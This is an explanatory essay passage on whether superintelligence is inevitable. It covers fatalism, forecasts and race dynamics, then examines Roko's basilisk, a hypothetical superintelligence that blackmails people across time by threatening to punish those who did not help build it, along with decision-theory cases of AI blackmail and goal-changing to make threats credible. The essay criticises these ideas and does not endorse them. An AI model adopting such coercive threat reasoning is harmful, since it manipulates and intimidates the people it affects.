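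To end development, governments would have to maintain an agreement while the technology got cheaper and their own leaders changed. The United States holds five presidential elections in 20 years. If each new term brought a 10% chance that the president would abandon the agreement, the agreement would have about a 59% chance of lasting through all five terms, even if China and everyone else kept to it.

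## If superintelligence is likely, is it pointless to resist?

Resistance can be worthwhile even if superintelligence is very likely. A forecast of superintelligence is partly a forecast of what people will do, so a high probability doesn't show that their actions make no difference. Even if nobody could prevent superintelligence for ever, people could still affect when it arrives, who builds it and how safe it is. The view that resistance is pointless repeats a mistake that Greek philosophers discussed more than two thousand years ago.

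### The idle argument

The idle argument is about a sick person who is deciding whether to call a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
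4. So it is futile to call a doctor.

The same reasoning seems to show that a treaty against superintelligence is useless. If superintelligence is coming, the treaty won't stop it, and if it isn't coming, nobody needs the treaty.

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC), observed that anyone who accepted the idle argument would do nothing all their life. He also recorded a reply by Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC. The Stoics believed in fate, so Chrysippus had to explain why believers should still call doctors. He said that some events are fated on their own, while others are "confatal", or fated together with whatever brings them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with Oedipus's mother. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor.

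The idle argument seems to go wrong in its first premise, which treats "you will recover" as if it meant "you would recover even without a doctor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Chrysippus's reply is right, but adds that it is hard to say exactly which step fails in versions that leave out the word "fated".

If superintelligence is fated, it is surely confatal, meaning fated together with the actions that bring it about. Nobody thinks OpenAI will build it whether or not the company hires engineers and buys chips. The idle argument holds that acting is pointless if the outcome is fated. If that argument worked, it would give the engineers as good a reason to stop working as it gives campaigners to stop protesting.

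### Fatalism, determinism and forecasts

People often confuse fatalism with causal determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a fatalist thinks certain events will happen no matter what we do, perhaps because a god or some purpose in the universe guarantees them. Causal determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Under determinism, human actions are among the causes. For example, the past might already have settled that governments will sign a treaty in 2029 and it will work.

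Cicero reports an objection from another Greek philosopher, Carneades, that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right. But his objection is about whether our choices are free, whereas the idle argument concludes that they have no effect. Our choices could have effects even if they aren't free, just as a thermostat affects the temperature of a house without having free will.

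*Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a version of the idle argument by Alexander, a later critic of the Stoics. Even if that version succeeds, Alexander used it to attack determinism, not to recommend idleness. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls the idea that human choices don't influence the future "barely coherent" on the face of it, and suggests it may simply express resignation.

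A subtler kind of fatalism uses only logic. Either it is already true that superintelligence will exist in 2040, or it is already false. If it is true, it seems nobody can make it false. Aristotle discussed the same puzzle about a future sea battle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of John, who shaved one morning. It was true beforehand that he would shave, but he could have chosen not to, and then it would have been false all along. Likewise, if a ban lasts until 2041, it was never true that superintelligence would exist in 2040.

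A confident forecast is different from both fatalism and determinism. People can predict some events very reliably without knowing whether the world is deterministic, and in a deterministic world many events would still be too complicated to predict.

| View | What it implies about superintelligence | Could resistance change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | It will arrive whatever anyone does | No |
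| Causal determinism | The past has settled whether it arrives, partly by settling what people do | Yes, if people resist |
| Confident forecast | It will probably arrive, given what people will probably do | Yes |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2045. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious international campaign against it, which would lower the probability to 50%. Without a campaign, she thinks it is certain. Her overall forecast is

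(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.9

The forecaster thinks a campaign would halve the probability, but someone who saw only her 90% forecast might decide a campaign was hopeless. It is high mainly because she doubts people will try. If everyone gave up after reading it, the probability would rise to 100%.

### Why not now?

Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually, it wouldn't follow that people should build it now. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 separates three claims that people often run together: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build and spread it as fast as you can. Like Borretti, jodi7768 draws a comparison with death. Most people accept that nobody can stop death, but hardly anyone concludes that we should have more of it.

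There may be a good argument for hurrying, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence being inevitable. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, and those who die during a delay would never benefit.

Inevitability weakens the argument for speed. Turning down superintelligence now risks losing its benefits for good only if it might never come. If it is certain to come, waiting ten years means losing only ten years of benefits, while a disaster caused by rushing could be permanent.

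Safeguards also depend on choice. In The Guardian, Lovely writes that competition keeps developers from taking all the precautions that even their own safety teams want, because testing costs money and delays products. A campaign that failed to prevent superintelligence might still make it safer by winning a law that required every developer to run the same tests.

Lovely gives several examples of campaigns that achieved part of what they wanted. In April 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion disrupted London to demand that Britain reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2025. Britain didn't adopt that date, but Lovely credits the protests with Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign helped close more than a third of American coal plants in its first five years. Cheap natural gas also helped, so it is hard to know how much the campaign achieved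 alone. Lovely also credits the Nuclear Freeze movement with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about disarmament. Reagan had firmly opposed it, but in 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

### "Someone else will do it"

Suppose the leading developer would build superintelligence in 2035 and its closest rival would build it in 2036. If the leader withdraws, someone else still builds it, but a year later. That would give safety researchers another year to work and governments another year to negotiate.

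The effect might be uncertain. If there is only a 10% chance that withdrawing causes the one-year delay, the expected delay is 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 months. For one engineer it would be much smaller. Suppose the leader's one-year advantage depends equally on 1,000 researchers, and the company can't replace any of them. A year has 8,760 hours, so each researcher accounts for

8,760 / 1,000 ≈ 9 hours

If the company quickly hired someone almost as good, the delay might be only minutes. An engineer could reasonably decide that this effect is too small to give up her career for, but she would still have an effect. A nine-hour delay would also be shared by everyone on Earth, and her resignation might influence her colleagues.

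Withdrawing can also change who builds superintelligence, for better or worse. Suppose the leader's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's would have a 15% chance. The leader's withdrawal would still make a catastrophe more likely if an extra year of safety research reduced the rival's risk to 12%, but less likely if it reduced that risk to 8%.

The race argument also combines two conflicting claims, that stopping would be pointless and that a less responsible company would take over. If the replacement would be more dangerous, stopping does make a difference, by increasing the danger. To justify continuing, the developer then has to show that the extra danger outweighs the value of the delay that stopping would bring.

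### Can the belief make itself true?

Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who studied simultaneous discoveries, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but makes people act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and because the bank has lent most of it out, it fails. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet.

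Fisher and Severini's argument about AGI implies that superintelligence is more like the bank. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) describes "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AGI because it seems near. Researchers join the companies building it because they think the future lies there. Governments put off regulation because they don't want to hold back their own companies while foreign rivals advance. Other kinds of AI then lose money and staff, which makes the predicted future more likely.

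*On Inevitability* describes how the belief that superintelligence is inevitable affects people with different aims. Executives conclude that they must build it first, and security officials conclude that their country must beat China. Many safety researchers look for ways to make superintelligence go well and never ask whether to stop it.

The belief could raise the probability of superintelligence without making it certain. Let b be people's average confidence that superintelligence will arrive by some date, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the actual probability is

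p = 0.2 + 0.6b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of superintelligence would be 20% if nobody expected it and 80% if everyone were certain of it, and that it rises linearly with confidence in between. People who were certain would then be overconfident. The only confidence that matches the probability it produces is 50%, because 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5. In this example, the feedback between belief and action raises the chance from 20% to 50%, which is a large increase but still leaves superintelligence far from inevitable.

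If superintelligence arrives only because people believed it would, it wasn't inevitable in the strict sense, since they could have stopped believing. Or the belief might only make it arrive sooner. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land coined the word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to make itself real, and he and his colleagues wrote fiction about the future in the hope of bringing it about. Similarly, in the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, people help to build a superintelligence because they fear it will punish them if they don't.

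### Evidence that the belief changes behaviour

O'Sullivan doesn't measure any of these effects, and the evidence for them is thin. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) describes some of the best, Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi's research on the scientists and engineers behind NASA's space missions. Messeri and Vertesi found that teams project their current work into a planned future, which the two researchers call a "projectory". The shared plan helps people work together and carry on when funding is uncertain.

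This suggests that a stated future can influence what people work on. But Messeri and Vertesi studied two large missions that NASA had repeatedly proposed and postponed since the 1960s, so a projectory can organise people's work for decades without coming true. The scientists also wanted the missions to fly, and would probably have worked towards them even if they hadn't thought them inevitable.

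The chip industry is a more successful example. From the 1990s, chipmakers published shared roadmaps that assumed the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling on schedule. Each company had a reason to keep up because it expected its rivals to. But the companies also had to spend far more on research for each doubling, so the prediction alone wasn't enough.

America's mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb is the best evidence that fear of rivals can have this effect. But that fear was about one enemy in wartime, and American leaders could act on it without believing the bomb was inevitable.

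None of these cases separates belief in inevitability from other motives. An investor might put money into AI because she expects profits in the next five years, without any opinion about superintelligence. To isolate the belief's effect, researchers would have to compare people who agreed about profits and rivals but disagreed about whether superintelligence was inevitable. The belief might even make some people less willing to help build superintelligence, because if they are sure that others will build it, they could decide to save their money.

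### Who benefits from saying it?

O'Sullivan argues that talk of inevitability serves the people who assert it. Executives who warn that superintelligence is coming, and say that only they can build it responsibly, attract investment and avoid democratic oversight. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". He also points out that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. A date that close justifies spending now, but nobody has to answer for the prediction soon.

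jodi7768 adds that companies need the claim to raise money. If they stopped calling AI inevitable, they might not be able to pay for the chips and energy to build it, which would make it less inevitable. The claim also has opposite effects on different audiences, since it discourages opponents while reassuring investors that the project isn't a fantasy.

Lovely asks why anyone would bother to argue for something that is bound to happen. He answers that many of AI's promoters suspect resistance could work. In the few polls on the question, he writes, large majorities of Americans said they didn't want superhuman AI. Calling it inevitable lets promoters avoid a debate about whether to build it, which he thinks they would lose.

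People can have innocent reasons to argue that something is inevitable, though. Forecasters announce that a hurricane is coming so that people can board up their windows. Many people who warn about superintelligence also want others to prepare, and would be glad to be wrong. But that reason applies only to warnings like these, so it doesn't explain why someone would use inevitability to persuade people not to regulate AI.

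A motive for making a claim also doesn't make the claim false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and the drug may still work. The way to find out is to look at the trials or, for superintelligence, at measured progress and the obstacles. O'Sullivan's history of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a prediction that was wrong in 1960 could be right today. His essay also predates the large gains in AI of 2026.

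Critics of AI, boyd observes, often make equally deterministic claims, such as that social media will destroy democracy, because these claims appeal to funders and make good opinion pieces. She recommends thinking in probabilities instead, as a good doctor does with a cancer patient. Chemotherapy makes some outcomes more likely without determining what will happen, and the doctor and patient can change the treatment as they learn more.

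### Resisting and preparing

If people wrongly think superintelligence is avoidable and put all their effort into a ban that fails, they may have no safety research, no plan for mass unemployment and no way to detect a system that is escaping control. Borretti grants that if superintelligence were inevitable, it would probably be rational to keep looking for a safe way to build it, even if the problem looked impossible.

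Borretti thinks the opposite mistake is more common. For example, some safety researchers respond to the prospect of AI taking every job by proposing laws and institutions to protect people afterwards. He doubts that any law could protect people for long once the state no longer needed their work or taxes. He thinks the only solution is to prevent superintelligence, and that people who are certain it is coming won't consider this.

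A society can resist superintelligence and prepare for it at the same time. If a campaign reduced the chance of superintelligence by 2045 from 80% to 60%, that would be a great success for anyone who fears it, but superintelligence would still be more likely than not, so preparation would remain urgent. Some measures serve both purposes. If governments kept records of who owns the most advanced chips, they could use those records to enforce a ban or, if the ban failed, to find the data centre running a dangerous system.

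## Does Roko's basilisk need superintelligence to be guaranteed?

Roko's basilisk doesn't need superintelligence to be guaranteed. The threat has a point only if people's help could make a superintelligence arrive sooner or make it more likely to arrive at all. If it were certain to arrive on a fixed date, it would gain nothing by threatening people who failed to help. Still, the argument is more frightening to people who believe that someone will build the machine anyway, because they overlook the simplest way to avoid the punishment, which is for nobody to build it.

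### What Roko argued

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, founded the community blog LessWrong in 2009. On July 23, 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument there about Yudkowsky's proposal to build a superintelligence that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such a machine would have a good reason to start work early. RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, notes in its hostile but detailed article *Roko's basilisk* that more than 150,000 people die every day.

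Roko worried that the machine might hurry its own creation by punishing people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. Later writers usually turn this into a threat against anyone who knew the machine might exist and didn't help to create it. That version has five premises:

1. A superintelligence will exist.
2. It will want to have existed sooner.
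3. It will be able to find out who knew about it and failed to help.
4. A threat of punishment can influence people who foresee it.
5. It will carry out the threat.

If all five are true, people who understand the argument should help or expect to suffer. People who have never heard of it are safe, because a threat can't influence anyone who doesn't know about it. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because Roko's post supposedly endangered anyone who read it.

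If the machine arrived after someone's death, it might punish a simulation of that person instead. *Roko's basilisk* objects that much of the information needed to make an accurate copy would no longer exist, and that people who don't regard a copy as themselves have no reason to fear for it. Both objections matter less if superintelligence arrives within a few decades, because many of the people it might blame would still be alive.

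Roko meant his argument as a reason not to build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, according to Rob Bensinger, who wrote about the episode in 2015. If building a machine would lead to torture, people can obey it in advance or build something else. A commenter told Roko that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute than to raise money for it, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger also notes that people often accuse LessWrong of using the basilisk to ask for donations but never cite an example.

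Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later called the deletion a huge mistake. He said he had never believed Roko's version, but had worried that someone might find a variant that worked. Roko had also reported that one person was having nightmares about the idea. The ban made the basilisk famous and led many outsiders to assume that LessWrong's readers believed in it, though most of those who commented had rejected it. *Roko's basilisk* reports that in a 2016 survey of 1,606 readers, 79% said they had never felt any anxiety about it. About 9% said they had, and another 12% said they had but only because they worried about everything. The readers chose whether to take part, so they may not represent LessWrong's readers as a whole.

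### How a future machine could influence the present

A blackmailer normally has to send the victim a message, and a machine in 2050 can't send one to 2026. Roko avoided this problem with an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. They play once, without communicating, and each knows the other is identical.

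Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, tells an agent to choose whichever action will have the best effects. Neither program's choice has any effect on the other's. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, then

expected payoff from cooperating = 2p

expected payoff from defecting = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. But identical programs always make the same choice, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the programs should cooperate, because their choices are logically connected even though neither causes the other. Many decision theorists disagree and think it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself.

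The connection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you 90% of the time. If you cooperate, you can expect (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 0) = 1.8 points. If you defect, you can expect (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2.

Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, which takes such connections into account. Two agents who use it can cooperate if each knows how the other reasons. Roko applied the same idea to agents who live at different times. Suppose a person today can work out what a future machine would do. If the machine would punish people who refuse to help, the person foresees this and helps, but otherwise the person might do nothing. The machine might therefore decide to punish, because machines that do so get built sooner. The punishment itself would come too late to cause anything, but foreseeing it would already have led the person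 to help.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's simplest objection is that a machine that already exists has no reason to punish anyone for the past. Punishment would use resources and couldn't bring the machine into existence any earlier. If it has no benefit, it would be a waste even if, as a defender might reply, it took only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources.

This objection is conclusive under causal decision theory, but Yudkowsky rejects that theory, so he needed a further reason. He points out that even two players who both want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma must know a great deal about each other. He thinks nobody on Earth knows enough about a future superintelligence to give it that kind of hold over them, even if they tried. Without such knowledge, the machine does better by bluffing. It benefits if people expect punishment, but once they have made their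 decisions, it can avoid the effort of punishing them. People who can't tell a bluff from a real threat will act the same way whether or not the machine would really punish them.

A believer in the basilisk can fairly answer that people don't need to understand the whole machine, only a short piece of reasoning about punishment that fits into five premises. But people can follow that reasoning without knowing whether a particular machine would act on it. That depends on the machine's goals, the decision theory it uses and any restrictions its builders gave it, and people today know none of these.

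*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AGI could make its threats believable by publicly changing its own goals, so that everyone could see it would now want to carry out the threats. This might work well against people who are alive to see the change, but the basilisk would be threatening people who lived before it existed, and they can't inspect its goals.

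Yudkowsky also argues that rational agents ignore blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that shows why this could be a good policy. An AI has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly has written a virus that, once released, will cost them both at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is going to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than not paying, so an AI that follows causal decision theory will pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus.

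A machine that could predict people well enough to blackmail them across time could also predict who would refuse, so it would have no reason to threaten those people. However, nobody has yet worked out a complete decision theory and proved that agents who follow it can't be blackmailed. The argument also assumes that the machine would make threats only if they could work. Refusing wouldn't protect people from a machine that punished everyone who refused, including those it could never have influenced, though that machine would not be acting for the reason Roko gave.

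The threat could even backfire. Roko responded to his own argument by opposing the machine, and if most people reacted as he did, a policy of punishment would make the machine less likely to exist. A superintelligence should be able to foresee this. The fourth premise, that a threat can influence people, would still be true, but that influence would give the machine a reason not to threaten anyone.

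Yudkowsky's last objection applies only to Roko's original version, in which the AI is friendly. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at about zero, and said that if he ever expected a design to do so he would "just build a different AI instead". But an indifferent or cruel superintelligence might also want to have existed sooner, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with an earlier start.

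### A fixed date makes the threat pointless

The objections so far concern the later premises. People who repeat the argument often treat the first premise, that a superintelligence will exist, as easy to accept. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on a new AI because of the basilisk, and his explanation, quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, begins "If the rise of an all-powerful artificial intelligence is inevitable". RationalWiki's summary calls the machine "hypothetical, but inevitable". But the argument works very differently depending on what people think is inevitable.

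Suppose a superintelligence will start running on January 1, 2045, whatever anyone does. Adding or losing a thousand engineers wouldn't change the date. The machine may wish it had existed sooner, but if it punished people for not helping, it would be punishing them for failing to do something impossible. A cruel machine might punish them anyway, but it would have no reason to spare the people who had tried to help.

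Few people who call superintelligence inevitable mean that its date is fixed. In Borretti's terms, a superintelligence could be 20-inevitable and still arrive in five years or fifteen, depending on how hard people work on it. So the basilisk is compatible with quite strong claims of inevitability, though not with the claim that the date is fixed.

The guarantee would also have to cover one particular machine. If some superintelligence were certain to start running in 2045, but any of three companies might build it, each company's future machine could still gain from a threat, because people's help might decide which of the three gets to exist. This also makes the first premise too weak for the argument, which requires a superintelligence that punishes people who didn't help it, not just any superintelligence. Even conclusive evidence that superintelligence is coming wouldn't show that a punishing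 one is coming.

### A movable date gives it a purpose

The argument makes the most sense if the machine is certain to exist but people can influence when. In an earlier example, one researcher's work brought superintelligence forward by about nine hours. If the machine could prevent every death from the moment it started, at 150,000 deaths a day those nine hours would be worth

150,000 × 9/24 ≈ 56,000 lives

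A machine that only added up harms and benefits might rate punishing one person as a small harm compared with saving so many lives. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

Most people have much less influence than a leading researcher. *Roko's basilisk* cites the novelist Charles Stross, who points out that if the machine develops from a simpler AI that repeatedly improves itself, people today will have contributed only very indirectly to its existence. He compares blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendants would do. This is a good objection to the fairness of the punishment, but it is weaker against the machine's motive. At 150,000 deaths a day, each second of delay means nearly two more deaths, so the machine might care about even a very small influence.

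The meaning of "certain" is less clear here. A superintelligence won't appear if nobody works on it, so it can be certain only if enough people are certain to choose to build it, whether for money, for glory, or to cure diseases. In this version, the first premise is a prediction about other people. If the prediction is right, one person who refuses to help can't prevent the punishment, but if it is wrong, people could still avoid the punishment by not building the superintelligence.

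### If people can decline to build it

If superintelligence is not inevitable, the machine has an even stronger motive to threaten people, since their help might determine whether it ever exists. But if none of the people it threatens help, it will never exist to carry out the threat.

In an example invented for this report, ten people have heard of the basilisk, and at least two of them must help for it to be built. The example doesn't come from Roko or his critics. Each helper loses 1 point. If the basilisk is built, everyone who refused to help loses 100 points, and it has no other effect on anyone. The table shows what happens to one of the ten.

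| How many of the other nine help | If this person helps | If this person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses 1, and there is no machine | Loses nothing, and there is no machine |
| One | Loses 1, and the machine exists | Loses nothing, and there is no machine |
| Two or more | Loses 1, and the machine exists | Loses 100, and the machine exists |

If all ten people refuse to help, the machine is never built and can't punish them. None of them has a reason to change their mind, because a lone helper would lose a point without creating the machine. If one person panics and helps, the others still do best by refusing, because the machine would still need a second helper.

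Once two or more people help, though, anyone else who refuses loses 100 points instead of the 1 point they would lose by helping. If all ten help, none of them has a reason to stop. Each has lost a point creating something nobody wanted, and the only benefit is that it doesn't punish them.

The outcomes where all ten people refuse and where all ten help are both stable, just as joint restraint and a race were in the assurance game. All ten are better off if they all refuse. But a person who is sure the machine will exist ignores the first two rows of the table and looks only at the last, where helping is the better choice. If all ten think this way, they build the machine and their belief comes true, as depositors' fears do in a bank run.

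The blog post *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* treats the argument as a claim that people will inevitably build the machine because they fear it. It replies that the argument proves only that the basilisk is inevitable *if* it is possible. Nobody has proved that any superintelligence is possible, but even this conditional claim is too strong. In the model, everyone knows that the basilisk is possible, yet ten people who refuse to build it will still never see it.

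Building a real superintelligence would take far more than two people. If it took 1,000, a person who refused to help would be in no danger as long as no more than 999 others helped. Refusal is therefore much more robust than it appears in the model, because a few frightened people couldn't build the machine alone.

As far as anyone knows, nobody is working on a basilisk, so the present situation is roughly universal refusal. This is true even though people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence, because they aren't trying to build one that tortures people for failing to help. They would have good reasons not to, since their families and friends would be among the victims. By Roko's original standard they might be victims themselves, because few of them give away everything they can.

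The objection is stronger if developers can't control what they create, because they might build a punishing machine by accident. Refusing to build a basilisk then wouldn't be enough, and people would have to refuse to build any superintelligence they couldn't control. But they would want to do that anyway, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could be disastrous even if it never punished anyone for past behavior.

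### Why a small chance might seem to be enough

People can't usually be sure that everyone else will refuse. Let q be the probability that at least two of the other nine help. Refusing then costs 100q points on average, and helping costs 1 point for certain. Refusing is better only if q is below 1%. In general, if helping costs c and the punishment costs D, refusing is better when

q < c / D

Showing that the machine might never exist isn't enough to refute the argument. If the punishment is a million times as bad as the burden of helping, a one in a million chance of it is enough to make helping look sensible. If the punishment is infinitely bad, any chance above zero is enough.

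The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal similarly argued that people who aren't sure God exists should live as believers, because they would lose something finite and might gain an infinite reward. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler explores this resemblance and treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, meaning a commitment that takes a religious form without belonging to a recognised religion.

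This version of the basilisk barely depends on superintelligence being inevitable. Persuading a believer that the chance of superintelligence is 50% instead of 100% only halves an enormous expected harm. A few months after his post, Roko himself wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. He was worried about the harm even after multiplying it by a small probability, which he put at something like 1 in 500.

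*Roko's basilisk* replies that the argument depends on so many premises that the probability of them all being true is negligible. If each of the five premises had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all five being true would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That is a good reason not to worry, but it doesn't refute the wager, because the believer can always imagine a punishment bad enough to outweigh the low probability.

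We might instead reject the rule that lets the believer do this. LessWrong's readers discuss the problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens something terrible if you refuse. If you doubt him, he makes the threat a million times worse. Someone who always gave in to a large enough threat would have to hand over everything they owned to anyone who could invent one. Most people conclude that something is wrong with letting such tiny probabilities control decisions. But decision theorists haven't agreed on a replacement for the rule, so it helps to have replies that work even if the rule is right.

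### Rival basilisks

Pascal considered a God who rewards belief, but not one who rewards honest doubt or one who punishes people for believing only because they hoped for a reward. This "many gods" objection also applies to the basilisk, and Roko accepted it in 2020, according to *Roko's basilisk*.

*Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* lists several rivals, including a machine that tortures anyone who helped the standard basilisk, and one that punishes people who didn't help it but also farms sweet potatoes. The same argument would prove that all of them must come into existence. That can't be right, because some would destroy others. For example, if one machine arrived in 2115 and destroyed every machine of another kind, a machine of that other kind couldn't take over in 2120.

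Let a be the probability that some machine will punish you for refusing to help it, and let b be the probability that some machine will punish you for helping. If both punishments are equally bad, then

expected benefit of helping = (a − b) × D − c

Suppose a is 3 in a million, b is 2 in a million, D is 10 million and c is 1. The expected benefit of helping is 10 − 1 = 9 points, so you should help. If you swap a and b, the expected benefit becomes −10 − 1 = −11, and you should refuse. A worse punishment makes the difference between a and b matter more, but it doesn't show which is larger. If the punishments are infinite, the calculation subtracts one infinity from another and has no answer.

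A defender can argue that a must be larger than b because a machine that punishes people who refuse to help it might be more likely to exist than one that punishes its own helpers, which would discourage people from building it. This is right about the more whimsical examples, such as a machine that tortures people in proportion to how much they helped it, which nobody has any reason to expect.

But other machines could have good reasons to punish people for helping the basilisk. Two possible superintelligences might compete for the same engineers and money, and each would gain by threatening anyone who worked for the other. A benevolent one might also want to discourage people from giving in to threats. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel out the effects of blackmail, so that no superintelligence had a motive to attempt it. It might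 do that without hurting anyone, for example by protecting the people who had refused. But rewarding people for refusing would give them a reason not to help, as punishment for helping would.

Rivals could also compete on price. A machine that demanded only a dollar would find more helpers than one that demanded a person's entire income, and a machine that offered a reward might find even more. If future machines could bargain with people today, there is no obvious reason why the cruellest and most expensive offer would win.

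### The wager changes its own odds

The basilisk also differs from Pascal's wager because believing in God doesn't affect whether he exists, while helping a machine that isn't inevitable makes it more likely to exist. The basilisk wager can therefore increase the danger it is supposed to protect people from.

Roko's machine would punish people who gave less than everything they could. Someone who gave it half their income would make it more likely to exist but still fail to meet its demands, and might end up in more danger than someone who gave nothing. Roko noticed part of this problem. He wrote that people could respond to the threat by giving more, but that thinking this way would make the machine even more likely to want to punish them.

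We can write the chance of punishment as the chance that the machine exists multiplied by the chance that it punishes people if it exists:

P(punishment) = P(exists) × P(punishes | exists)

People who give in may make the machine more likely to exist, because they work to build it, and more likely to use threats, because their obedience gives it a reason to think that threats work. People who firmly refuse may reduce both probabilities. So the wager is wrong to treat the probability of punishment as fixed.

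One person changes these probabilities very little, as a believer could point out, but the benefit of obeying is also uncertain and may be just as small. The wager assumes that the machine will notice who obeyed and keep its promise to spare them. A machine that might bluff about the punishment might also break that promise, and it would no longer need their help once it existed.

*Roko's basilisk* adds that the machine would face its own wager. It couldn't prove that its world was real, and a more powerful AI might have simulated that world to see whether the machine would torture people. This argument depends on the same kind of speculation as the basilisk, so it shouldn't reassure anyone much by itself. But someone who thinks remote possibilities should govern a person's behaviour can't easily claim that they wouldn't affect a superintelligence.

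### What contingency defeats

If superintelligence is not inevitable, we can reject the version of Roko's basilisk in which people should help build the machine because it will exist anyway. If enough people refuse, it will never exist, and nobody will need protection from it. A person who refuses alone is less safe, because others may still build it.

The possibility that everyone refuses to build the machine doesn't defeat the version of Roko's basilisk in which the machine is certain to exist and only its date can change, because anyone who accepts that premise has already ruled out universal refusal. Evidence that the machine might never be built would be a reason to reject the premise. It wouldn't defeat the version modeled on Pascal's wager, which requires only a small chance that the machine will exist.

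Both versions rely on the later premises, which are much less plausible than the first. Even if superintelligence were certain, people today couldn't tell a real threat from a bluff, and a machine that already existed would probably gain nothing by carrying out the threat. The basilisk is therefore not a good reason to fear superintelligence, though there may be others.
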